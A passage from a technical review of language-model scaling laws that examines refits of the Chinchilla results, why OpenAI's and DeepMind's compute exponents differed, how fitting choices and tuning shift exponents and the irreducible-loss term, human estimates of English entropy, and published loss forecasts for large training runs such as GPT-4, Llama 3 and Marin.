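The second problem was in the fitting program, and its first sign was an implausibly narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for the best model size was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the recovered runs and got a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. An interval as narrow as the original would have required roughly 600,000 training runs.

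One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer stops when improvements become negligible, so it stopped too early. It also stopped early on each resampled dataset, with the coefficients still close to their starting values, so the estimates looked far more certain than they were.

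The refitted coefficients are better supported than the originals, but E remains uncertain. The recovered points cover only part of a sweep of more than 400 models, and adding back five outliers raises E from 1.82 to 1.89. *Skaling* fits the additive form to the DeepMind runs and obtains an E of 1.91.

### Why the OpenAI and DeepMind compute results differed

The best model size grew with compute to the power of 0.73 in OpenAI's sweep and about 0.50 in DeepMind's. This exponent describes how to divide compute between model size and training data, but some causes of the disagreement also distort the curve of loss against compute. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedules for the disagreement, but two re-analyses from 2024 found that the schedules had little effect on the exponent.

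Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to the way OpenAI counted parameters. In DeepMind's models, the embeddings grow roughly as the cube root of the other parameters:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out embeddings. In a small model the embeddings are most of the total, so N grows much faster than the total does, and a fit to N gives a steeper exponent. Pearce and Song put this relationship into Hoffmann's joint form and simulated models in OpenAI's size range. The best N grew as C^0.74 with the original DeepMind coefficients and as C^0.78 with the refitted ones, although both sets imply about C^0.5 for large models.

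"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" tests the effect of counting embedding parameters, using five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute was 0.49 with embeddings included and 0.74 without them. When the learning rate was tuned for each model, three different schedules all gave exponents between 0.46 and 0.49.

Porian and colleagues used experiments instead of a formula, with more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent after each correction to their imitation of OpenAI's setup. Each row keeps the earlier corrections, except that the last row uses a constant learning rate:

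| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the OpenAI sweep | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's models probably used the same parameters for the output layer and the embedding table, so leaving out embeddings also left out the output layer's compute. In Porian and colleagues' models, omitting it understates compute by about 10% for the largest model and 90% for the smallest.

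Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, models had to train on more text than was ideal to finish warmup, which made the best model size look too small at those budgets and the exponent too large. With OpenAI's fixed batch size, the best small models also trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, then tuned the batch size, the learning rate and a setting that controls how the optimizer averages past gradients.

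Porian and colleagues explain the drop from OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song explain the drop from 0.73, the figure Kaplan and colleagues got after adjusting for batch size. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept OpenAI's counting and warmup, they got 0.72, so tuning has about the same effect as OpenAI's adjustment. The remaining disagreement is about warmup, which Pearce and Song don't consider. Their counting correction alone accounts for the whole gap, but their simulation assumes well-trained models, and their training runs used about a thousandth of Porian and colleagues' compute. Porian and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence that warmup mattered too. Parameter counting is the largest cause in both accounts, and both imply that the distortion fades as models grow.

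Some of OpenAI's errors nearly cancelled out in the curve of loss against compute. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats, but counting the output layer, which OpenAI had left out, raised the compute attributed to those models. As a result, Porian and colleagues' first and last curves almost overlap, which they suggest may be a coincidence.

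A power law with a constant term extrapolated well only for runs with a tuned optimizer. Its exponent was about 0.1, twice the OpenAI value. To test the fit, Porian and colleagues trained their 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10^19 operations, and its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen training settings.

### What papers leave out, and what it changes

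Many published laws can't be checked this closely. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code, and 17 released the scores or model checkpoints behind the fit. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points in each fit used fewer than 50.

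Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer tested how much these details matter by changing one decision at a time and refitting three datasets: the recovered DeepMind points, Porian and colleagues' runs, and their own new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They mainly compared the recommended model size, which is harder to estimate precisely than the loss.

A common variant of Hoffmann's formula forces the parameter and data exponents to be equal. When fitted to only final checkpoints, this variant gave results much closer to Hoffmann's published law, both for the DeepMind points and for the new models. Leaving embeddings out of the compute had little effect, but leaving them out of the parameter count N substantially changed the fit to Porian and colleagues' runs.

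Starting values matter because the search can settle on coefficients that fit better than any similar ones but aren't the best overall. The usual remedy is to run the search from a grid of starting values, 4,500 in this case, and keep the best result. When the researchers instead started from Hoffmann's published coefficients, fitting the DeepMind data points produced almost the same coefficients, although the full grid found a better fit. Agreement with an earlier law is therefore weak evidence if the search started from that law's coefficients.

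The choice of error measure mattered less than most other decisions, but squared error, absolute error and two versions of the Huber loss still led to a wide range of recommended model sizes, with no consistent pattern across the datasets. Many papers take logarithms and fit a straight line, which avoids a difficult search for the best fit. *(Mis)Fitting* generally advises against this because the transformation exaggerates errors at small values.

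The predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters also depended strongly on which runs were included. Removing models above about 100 million parameters shifted it considerably. Fits that used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio below 18 at large compute budgets, while fits that used only runs with at least 22 put it above 22.

### Whether a power law is the right curve

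All these re-analyses assume some kind of power law. Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible family in 2022, called broken neural scaling laws, in which the exponent can change along the curve. With one break, the formula is

L = E + b × X^(−c) × [1 + (X/d)^(1/f)]^(−gf)

The reducible loss falls with exponent c well below the break at X = d and with exponent c + g well above it. The value of f sets how gradual the change is, and each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

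A broken power law can follow bends that an ordinary one can't, but it is hard to test with data from below the break. If the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.10 at the break, with f = 0.5, the reducible loss at a tenth of the break scale is only 0.025% above the unbroken curve, far too little to measure. At 100 times the break scale, it is 26% above. A good ordinary power-law fit to a sweep is therefore little evidence against a break at ten times the sweep's largest scale. The broken power law's extra coefficients also make it easier to fit noise.

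Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested the standard form at the other extreme. They trained models with 13.9 million and 91.6 million parameters on transcripts from children's homes and on synthetic conversations written for a two-year-old. The training sets ranged from 25,000 to 3.2 million words in eight sizes, with three random samples of text at each size. They fitted a power law in the amount of data, with a constant, and set five criteria before looking at the results:

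- The exponent had to be between 0.05 and 1.5, reasonably precise, and almost the same from different starting values.
- The power law had to fit clearly better than a straight line in the logarithm of the data, and not much worse than a quadratic. The comparison used AICc, a score that penalizes extra coefficients and is better when lower.
- It had to explain at least 98% of the weighted variation in loss, without large errors or long runs of errors in the same direction.
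- When they left out each size in turn, the fit to the others had to predict at least seven of the eight losses to within two standard deviations.
- The three samples had to give consistent exponents.

None of the main fits passed for either model or either kind of text. For the smaller model on the home transcripts, the power law explained 96.5% of the variation, but its AICc was 71.9, worse than the 58.5 for the straight line in the logarithm. In typical leave-one-out tests, it predicted at most two of the eight losses within the required margin.

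Feng and Frank set their criteria in advance, so they couldn't choose a standard that suited the outcome, and this makes the failure more convincing. But they trained every model for 20 epochs with the same poor settings. A separate search covered 20 combinations of model, text and data size, and for each one it found a better configuration, usually with stronger regularization and longer training. Porian and colleagues' poorly tuned runs also failed to follow a predictable curve. The child-scale result therefore shows that the standard form can fail for very small datasets under one fixed recipe, and Feng and Frank don't present it as evidence against power laws in general.

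### How much range is needed

The range needed depends on which curves a researcher wants to tell apart. Suppose the refitted DeepMind formula is exactly right and every run splits its compute in the best way. The loss is then 1.82 plus a part that falls as C^(−0.178), starting from a total of 2.93 nats at 10^19 operations. The table draws three rival curves through the true losses at both ends of a range and gives the error of each, in nats, at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

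| Range of compute, from 10^19 | Straight line in log C | Power law without a constant | Power law with E lower by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 100 times | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 times | 0.117 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 times | 0.174 | 0.133 | 0.029 |

The noise between random seeds in the OpenAI sweep is roughly 0.02 nats. At that noise level, a hundredfold range is enough to reject the first two rivals, but an error of 0.1 in E starts to stand out only over a 1,000- to 10,000-fold range. Many runs help because their noise averages out. But a fitted curve doesn't have to pass through the endpoints, so it can spread the error over the whole range and make it harder to see.

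*Ambiguous Fits* measures the same problem on real data. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the additive joint form to four published sets of runs, including the recovered DeepMind points, using a standard search from 3,125 starting values. They looked for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well, and extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed in the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

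Part of this spread came from imperfect searches. To find out how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the formula so that raising any coefficient could only raise the predicted losses for the training runs. For any box of possible coefficients, two opposite corners give the highest and lowest predictions, which limit how good any fit inside the box can be. Their algorithm discards boxes that can't contain the best fit and keeps dividing the rest. The standard search's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum.

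But the ambiguity would remain even with a better search. On artificial data with a single scale variable, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum gave estimates of the compute needed for the same loss that differed 75-fold. For the full joint form, guaranteed limits on the predictions would have taken too much computation, so the range of 14 to 146 comes from a local search and the true range could be wider.

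These factors correspond to fairly small differences in loss. Under the refitted DeepMind formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by only about 0.05 nats. A small error in forecast loss can therefore mean a large error in the compute needed to reach a particular loss.

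## Exponents and irreducible loss compared across labs and years

Re-analyses fit the same training runs in a different way. Between labs, the text, tokenizer, architecture, training settings and fitting method all differ at once. An exponent that stayed the same despite all these differences would probably reflect something about language itself.

### Published fits side by side

The table below puts fits from earlier sections next to two from 2026 on public collections of web text. For the first, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained five model sizes on four amounts of text from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. They repeated the text and tuned the number of epochs, the weight decay and the learning rate for each of the 20 combinations. Their formula couples model size with the number of unique tokens, U:

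L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

Here α is the exponent for parameters when text is unlimited, and ρ sets how sharply the loss switches from being limited by parameters to being limited by data. The typical error was 0.008 nats, compared with 0.027 for the additive formula.

The second is the C4 row, from Kricheli and colleagues. Each cell has two values because they fitted the same formula to two selections of runs.

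| Group and year | Text and vocabulary size | Range | Formula | Exponents | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, Baidu, 2017 | Billion Word Dataset, 10,000 | 400-fold in D | Power law | D: 0.066 | None |
| Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 | WebText2, 50,257 | Eight orders of magnitude in C | Separate power laws | N: 0.076, D: 0.095, C: 0.050 | None |
| Brown and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 | Filtered web pages, 50,257 | N: 100,000 to 175 billion | Power law | C: 0.048 | None |
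| Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind, 2022 | MassiveText, 32,000 | N: 70 million to 16 billion | Additive | N: 0.34, D: 0.28, C: 0.154 | 1.69 nats |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024 | 240 of the DeepMind runs | As above | Additive | N: 0.35, D: 0.37, C: 0.178 | 1.82 nats |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, Meta, 2026 | Web pages, several vocabularies | C: 10^19 to 2 × 10^21 | Power law plus constant | C: 0.181 | 0.68 to 0.70 bits per byte |
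| Ajroldi and colleagues, 2026 | OpenEuroLLM data | N: 48 million to 1.7 billion | Additive | C: 0.13 | 1.42 nats |
| The same runs | As above | As above | Coupled | C: 0.084 | 1.03 nats |
| Kricheli and colleagues, Syracuse and Amazon, 2026 | C4, 100,277 | N: 5 to 77 million | Additive, with repeated text discounted | N: 0.88 or 0.14, D: 0.96 or 0.68 | 3.09 or 0 nats |
| Xu and colleagues, Michigan, 2026 | DCLM | N: 72 million to 1.4 billion | Coupled | N: 0.14, D: 0.125 | 0.31 nats |

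The first three rows give apparent exponents, which depend on how much of the loss was still reducible, so they can't be compared with the exponents in the rows below. The two OpenAI compute exponents are directly comparable and agree well, but they come from the same lab, which used similar methods for both.

Among the fits with a constant term, the compute exponents are the easiest to compare because they don't depend on units. The additive and compute-only fits gave 0.13 to 0.18, Porian and colleagues' tuned runs gave about 0.1, and Wang and colleagues' eight recipes gave 0.21 to 0.24. With exponents from 0.10 to 0.24, ten times as much compute removes 21% to 42% of the reducible loss. Coupled fits need a separate comparison, since switching formulas lowered the OpenEuroLLM exponent by about a third on identical runs.

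Values of E can be compared only if they are measured on the same text and in the same units. Only three pairs of values in the table meet this condition, and each pair comes from a single set of runs.

The labs agree much better on the shape of the curve, which also appears outside ordinary web text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports nearly straight lines on log-log axes for 117 models trained on code. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) found the same trend on several kinds of test text, with only the fitted constants differing. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, three kinds of diffusion model had slopes similar to an ordinary model's but needed 14 to 32 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

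These results are good evidence that loss falls smoothly, and that multiplying resources by a given factor removes a roughly constant share of the reducible loss. They are weaker evidence for any exact formula, because most labs chose a power law in advance. They do not support a universal exponent.

### 485 published models

For a much broader comparison, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share an architecture and training text but differ in size and amount of training. The researchers fitted more than 1,000 laws, all with the additive formula. For each family they set aside the largest models, fitted the law to the rest and used it to predict the largest models' losses near the end of training.

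All five coefficients, including both exponents, often differed greatly between model families. The fitted data exponent was above 4 in one extreme case, a 70-million-parameter baseline from the Pythia project. But the coefficients tended to vary together. Three combinations of them accounted for 99.49% of the variation, and families with a larger parameter exponent also had a larger coefficient A.

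Simple arithmetic probably explains much of this. If a family's models have around N₀ parameters, the data mainly determine the size of the term A/N₀^α. Holding that term fixed gives

log A = constant + α log N₀

so any error in α produces a matching error in log A. Two families can therefore have very different published coefficients and fairly similar loss curves over the sizes that anyone trained.

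That may be why reusing coefficients from another model family's fit sometimes works. Choshen and colleagues took A and α from an earlier fit by Muennighoff and colleagues and estimated only the other coefficients for each new family. In the open OLMo family, checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. In Meta's OPT family, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15% to 37%, depending on which smaller model they were based on.

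Their best predictions were typically off by about 4% of the loss. They argue that predictions can't get much more accurate, since repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. By comparison, assuming that the large model would only match the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. Including checkpoints from partway through training improved the fits, although those from the first 10 billion tokens sometimes made the predictions worse. Leaving out these early checkpoints reduced the error for some model families from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

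A 4% error in total loss is a much larger fraction of the reducible loss. Under the refitted DeepMind formula, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 is reducible. Four percent of the total is 0.08 nats, or half the reducible loss. Comparisons of published models can therefore show that additive laws make useful rough predictions, but not whether two families share an exponent. Controlled sweeps with tuned settings are better suited to comparing exponents because their errors are well under 1%.

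### How tuning and training recipes move the curve

Some of the variation between labs comes from tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations they saw no law, with 64 a clear but imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. By contrast, all six ways they tried of counting parameters gave reasonable laws.

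Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to steepen the fitted curve, as Porian and colleagues' results also suggest. Two labs training the same architecture on the same text could get different exponents because of tuning alone.

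A change of recipe can also move the whole curve. Magic, a company that builds coding models, published its own measurements in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained models with a new recipe at four compute budgets, roughly ten times apart, and measured their loss in bits per byte on text held back from training. The last column gives the apparent exponent calculated from the two ends:

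| Test text | About 10^21 | About 10^22 | About 10^23 | About 10^24 | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.03 |
| Recent research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.05 |
| Worked maths problems | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.06 |

The apparent exponent doubles from one kind of text to another, although the models are the same.

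Magic also compared its curve with open-weight base models from other companies. By its measurements, DeepSeek V4 Pro had used 48 times as much compute as the new recipe would need to reach the same loss on private code, 45 times as much on research papers and 127 times as much on maths problems. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the figures were 47, 35 and 15. A recipe's measured efficiency therefore depends heavily on the test text.

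Magic reported these results on tests it built itself, and the code test includes the company's own codebase. Magic also chose its training data to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news. Each rival appears as one point, so the comparison can't show whether the new recipe changed the exponent or only shifted the curve to lower compute.

### Why E and the exponent trade off

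A fit to L = E + kX^(−a) mainly has to match two things: the loss in the middle of the data and the slope there. Differentiating with respect to ln X gives a slope of −a(L − E). If the data fix L and this slope, a higher exponent needs a smaller reducible loss and therefore a higher E:

E = L − s/a

where s is the size of the slope. Take a loss of 2.5 nats and the slope implied by Hoffmann's compute exponent and E. Each row below matches both exactly:

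| Exponent | E | Loss at a tenth of the compute | Loss at ten times the compute | Loss at a million times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.23 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 2.82 | 2.24 | 1.57 |
| 0.154 | 1.69 | 2.84 | 2.26 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 2.27 | 1.92 |

Over a hundredfold range, the losses in neighbouring rows differ by about 0.02 nats, which is about as much as loss varied between random seeds in OpenAI's sweep. Only the curvature distinguishes the rows, and it is the hardest feature to measure.

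The same trade-off appears in real fits. Kricheli and colleagues trained small models on five public corpora and chose the runs in two ways. One selection used 12 fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, between 1 and 5, while the other crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. They then fitted the formula for repeated text to each:

| Corpus | Exponent for N, fixed ratios | E, fixed ratios | Exponent for N, full grid | E, full grid |
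|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.88 | 3.09 | 0.14 | 0 |
| peS2o | 0.60 | 2.27 | 0.18 | 0 |
| RedPajama | 0.67 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Cosmopedia | 0.66 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.24 | 0 |

In every corpus, the higher exponent comes with the higher E. The full grids predicted held-out runs better in all five cases, even though an E of zero would mean that a perfect model could predict every word with certainty. A fit can evidently predict well near its data and still give an impossible value for E.

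### Estimates from human readers

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated the entropy, or unpredictability, of English long before there were language models to fit. A reader saw a passage of text and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and recorded how often readers needed one guess, two guesses and so on. If a reader ranks the possible letters correctly, these frequencies give upper and lower bounds on the entropy. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were about 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character.

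The number of guesses shows only the order in which a reader ranked the letters, and not how confident the reader was. Thomas Cover and Roger King therefore had people bet on the next letter, in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). A correct bet paid 27 times the stake. If S is the player's final capital, starting from 1, after n letters, the estimate is

entropy = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

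Cover and King estimated the entropy of English by having people bet on the next character of a text. A player who bets evenly on every character never gains anything, which gives an estimate of 4.75 bits per character. Better predictions make the player's money grow faster and lower the estimate. Their estimate was about 1.3 bits, in line with Shannon's upper bound.

Language models now predict text much better than the human estimate of 1.3 bits per character. Kimi-K2-Base reached 0.638 bits per byte on the test text in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, and a byte is usually one character in English. The comparison is rough because the passages differ and models also have to predict capital letters and punctuation. Even so, the gap suggests that the 1.3-bit estimate mostly reflects the limits of human guessing and betting.

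Every such measurement gives only an upper limit on the entropy. Shannon's figure of 0.6 is not a firm lower limit, because it assumes an ideal reader. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot show how much further the loss could fall.

### Hilberg's hypothesis and longer context

The entropy per character also depends on how much earlier text the predictor can see. In 1990, the German telecommunications engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Shannon's data and noticed that the new information in each character seemed to fall as a power of the context length. In its general form, his hypothesis gives the total information in a text of n characters as

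H(n) = hn + An^β

where β is between 0 and 1 and h is the information per character that remains with unlimited context. Dividing by n gives the average per character:

H(n)/n = h + An^(β−1)

The second term shrinks as the text gets longer but never reaches zero. Making the text 100 times as long reduces the term tenfold if β is 0.5, but only about 2.5-fold if β is 0.8.

One explanation is that texts reuse names, facts and phrases from a very large stock. A reader who has already met a character in a novel needs less information to predict the next mention, and a longer text allows more of these repeats. A predictor with a fixed amount of memory can't make use of all this repetition.

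Hilberg assumed that β was 0.5 and h was zero, so the unpredictability per character would approach zero as a text grew longer. His evidence was limited, since Shannon's readers saw at most 100 letters. Later versions of his hypothesis usually allow h to be positive. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, ran a compression program on much larger collections and found similar power-law behaviour across several languages. But the estimated exponent depends on the program, because a compressor only gives an upper limit on the information in a text.

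If the hypothesis is right, a longer context lowers a model's lowest possible loss. A fit to models with a 2,048-token context estimates at best h plus the second term for passages of that length. Its E should be higher than the E for models whose context holds whole books, even on the same text. A real model may gain less from a longer context than the formula allows, because it may not be able to use all of it.

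### Two readings of E

Henighan and colleagues read E as the entropy of the text. The best argument for this is that entropy must set some positive floor on the loss, and adding a constant to the formula usually improves extrapolation. Estimates of E can also be fairly stable when the test text and formula stay the same. Wang and colleagues' eight fits, which used different tokenizers and recipes, gave values between 0.82 and 0.87 bits per byte. Other groups' estimates for English are similar but lower. At about 3.9 characters per token, a typical figure for a vocabulary of 32,000, the two DeepMind fits in the table correspond to roughly 0.63 and 0.67 bits per character.

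The alternative is to treat E as a fitting constant that absorbs curvature the rest of the formula doesn't capture. The strongest evidence for this reading is that E can change greatly even when the text stays the same. Selecting different runs moved it from 3.09 nats to zero on C4, and using a different formula moved it from 0.45 to 0.03 on the StepFun runs. Xu and colleagues' value of 0.31 nats per token would be about 0.1 bits per byte, far below the other estimates. None of these numbers can be trusted as a property of the language. E can also include loss from a short context, an architecture that can't represent the text perfectly, or training settings that stop helping at large scale.

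It is safer not to treat E in the fits published so far as a measurement of a text's entropy, because the runs are too far from that floor or cover too narrow a range. The lowest loss that any model has reached on a text is firmer evidence than a fitted E, although it gives only an upper limit on the entropy.

If E is the entropy of the text, no future model with the same context length can average a loss below E on that kind of text, whatever its architecture or training recipe. A better model could do so if E is only a fitting constant.

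## Forecasts of loss checked against large training runs

Researchers who fit a curve after a large run has finished can change the formula or leave out inconvenient runs until the curve matches the result. They can't do this if they make the forecast before the run. Only some published tests were made that way. In others, the large run had already finished and the researchers left it out of the fit, so they could still see how well each choice of formula and runs predicted its loss.

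### GPT-4, DeepSeek LLM and Llama 3

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then fitted a power law in compute plus a constant to their losses. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from that run.

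OpenAI says the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy, but the evidence is a single chart. The text gives neither the predicted nor the actual loss, and the chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 instead of showing the number of operations, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast from what was published. The chart also covers the whole fall in loss from tiny models to GPT-4, so an error of a few percent would be hard to see.

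DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a similar chart in its 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM. It fitted a curve to the losses of small runs, which used 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 operations, and compared the curve with the losses of two larger models. DeepSeek trained these models, with 7 and 67 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, the 67-billion-parameter model used about 2,700 times as much compute as the largest small run. Both models' losses, in bits per byte, fell close to the curve. DeepSeek did not report a percentage error or publish a record of a forecast made before the two large runs.

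Meta's forecast for Llama 3 is weaker evidence about the loss curve because it was for a benchmark result. Meta trained models with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations each and used their losses to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter flagship model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The flagship used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the smaller runs.

To forecast performance on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta fitted a line relating compute to the log-probability that the small models gave to correct answers. It then converted log-probability into accuracy with a second curve, fitted to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models. The forecast slightly underestimated the flagship model's accuracy. The log-probability of an answer is a kind of loss, but it covers only a few tokens per question, and forecasting it accurately doesn't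 show that the loss on general text followed its own curve.

### Two large runs predicted from five small ones

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) quantified their forecast errors in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). About 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Developers often train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run after training, so Gadre and colleagues wanted a formula that would cover those models too.

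They rewrote the additive formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N. Since C = 6ND,

N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6)

If the exponents for parameters and data both equal 2η, substituting these into the formula gives

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where a and b are constants. Changing the ratio raises or lowers the reducible loss but leaves its exponent alone, so on log-log axes each ratio gives a parallel line. In the experiments the lines were roughly parallel from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter.

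Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula's four coefficients to five training runs. Four runs used models with 11 to 411 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth used the smallest model with 320 tokens per parameter. The fifth run is essential because runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters can't determine a and b separately, a problem that Kricheli and colleagues analysed. The five runs took 2.4 × 10^19 operations in total.

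The larger runs were:

- a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, or 640 per parameter, which took over 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined;
- a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, which took about 240 times as much by the 6ND rule.

The formula predicted both losses to within 0.7%, even though the models learned from RedPajama and the test text came from C4.

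These weren't blind forecasts. To choose the small models, the team searched over 435 configurations and dropped a group whose losses fell below the trend, probably because those models had trained for more steps than neighbouring ones. It then picked four configurations that followed the remaining trend, and noted that a curve through them also passed near models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The 900-billion-token run is the better test, because the team didn't retune its settings for other ratios. Runs at only 5 tokens per parameter didn't follow the trend, and forecasts of loss on code were often poor for models trained on C4.

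### Forecasts recorded in public

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, publishes forecasts before its runs finish. For its Delphi models, the team used small runs, with 300 times less compute, to forecast the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens with 10^23 operations. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models.

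An error of 0.2% at a loss of 2.25 nats is less than 0.005 nats. In OpenAI's 2020 sweep, loss varied by about 0.02 nats between random seeds. If Marin's runs vary by a similar amount, the forecast's accuracy was partly luck.

In spring 2026 the team preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, again trained with 10^23 operations. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced that the loss was lower than forecast. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the actual loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25. The scaling law therefore slightly overestimated the loss.

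Marin's next model was much larger, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and a planned training run of 2.7 × 10^24 operations. According to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, the team first fitted loss against compute for four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, which together took about 1% of the final run's compute. The team then publicly predicted the final score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

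In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the predictions. It finished pretraining on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). During the run, the team changed the mix of training data and lengthened the context from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Both changes can affect the loss, so the final loss tests the forecast curve only to the extent that the forecast allowed for them.

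### Why forecasts can work when exponents are uncertain

Forecasts can be accurate to within 1% even though published exponents differ widely, because E and the exponent trade off in a fit. If the fitted E is too low, the fitted reducible loss is too high, and the two errors nearly cancel, even somewhat beyond the fitted range. As compute grows further, the reducible loss shrinks while the error in E stays the same, so the errors no longer cancel.

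The original and refitted DeepMind coefficients show how this works. The table applies both to models with 20 tokens per parameter, starting from 3 × 10^21 operations, the largest of the fixed budgets in DeepMind's sweep. The original coefficients are the unrounded ones, all losses are in nats, and the gaps come from unrounded losses:

| Compute | Original: reducible | Original: total | Refitted: reducible | Refitted: total | Gap in total |
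|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^21 | 0.51 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 2.22 | 0.02 |
| 10 times as much | 0.36 | 2.05 | 0.27 | 2.08 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.12 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 0.08 |

The original fit's estimate of the irreducible loss, E, is 0.12 nats lower than the refitted one. At the starting point, the original fit's larger reducible loss offsets nearly all of that difference. It still offsets about three-quarters after a tenfold extrapolation, where the forecasts differ by only 1.5%, but less than half after a 10,000-fold extrapolation.

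Even then, the losses forecast by the original and refitted formulas differ by only about 4%, which would look like good agreement on many charts. The difference in compute is much larger. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.89 at about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, while the refitted one predicts that loss at 3 × 10^25, or 23 times as many.

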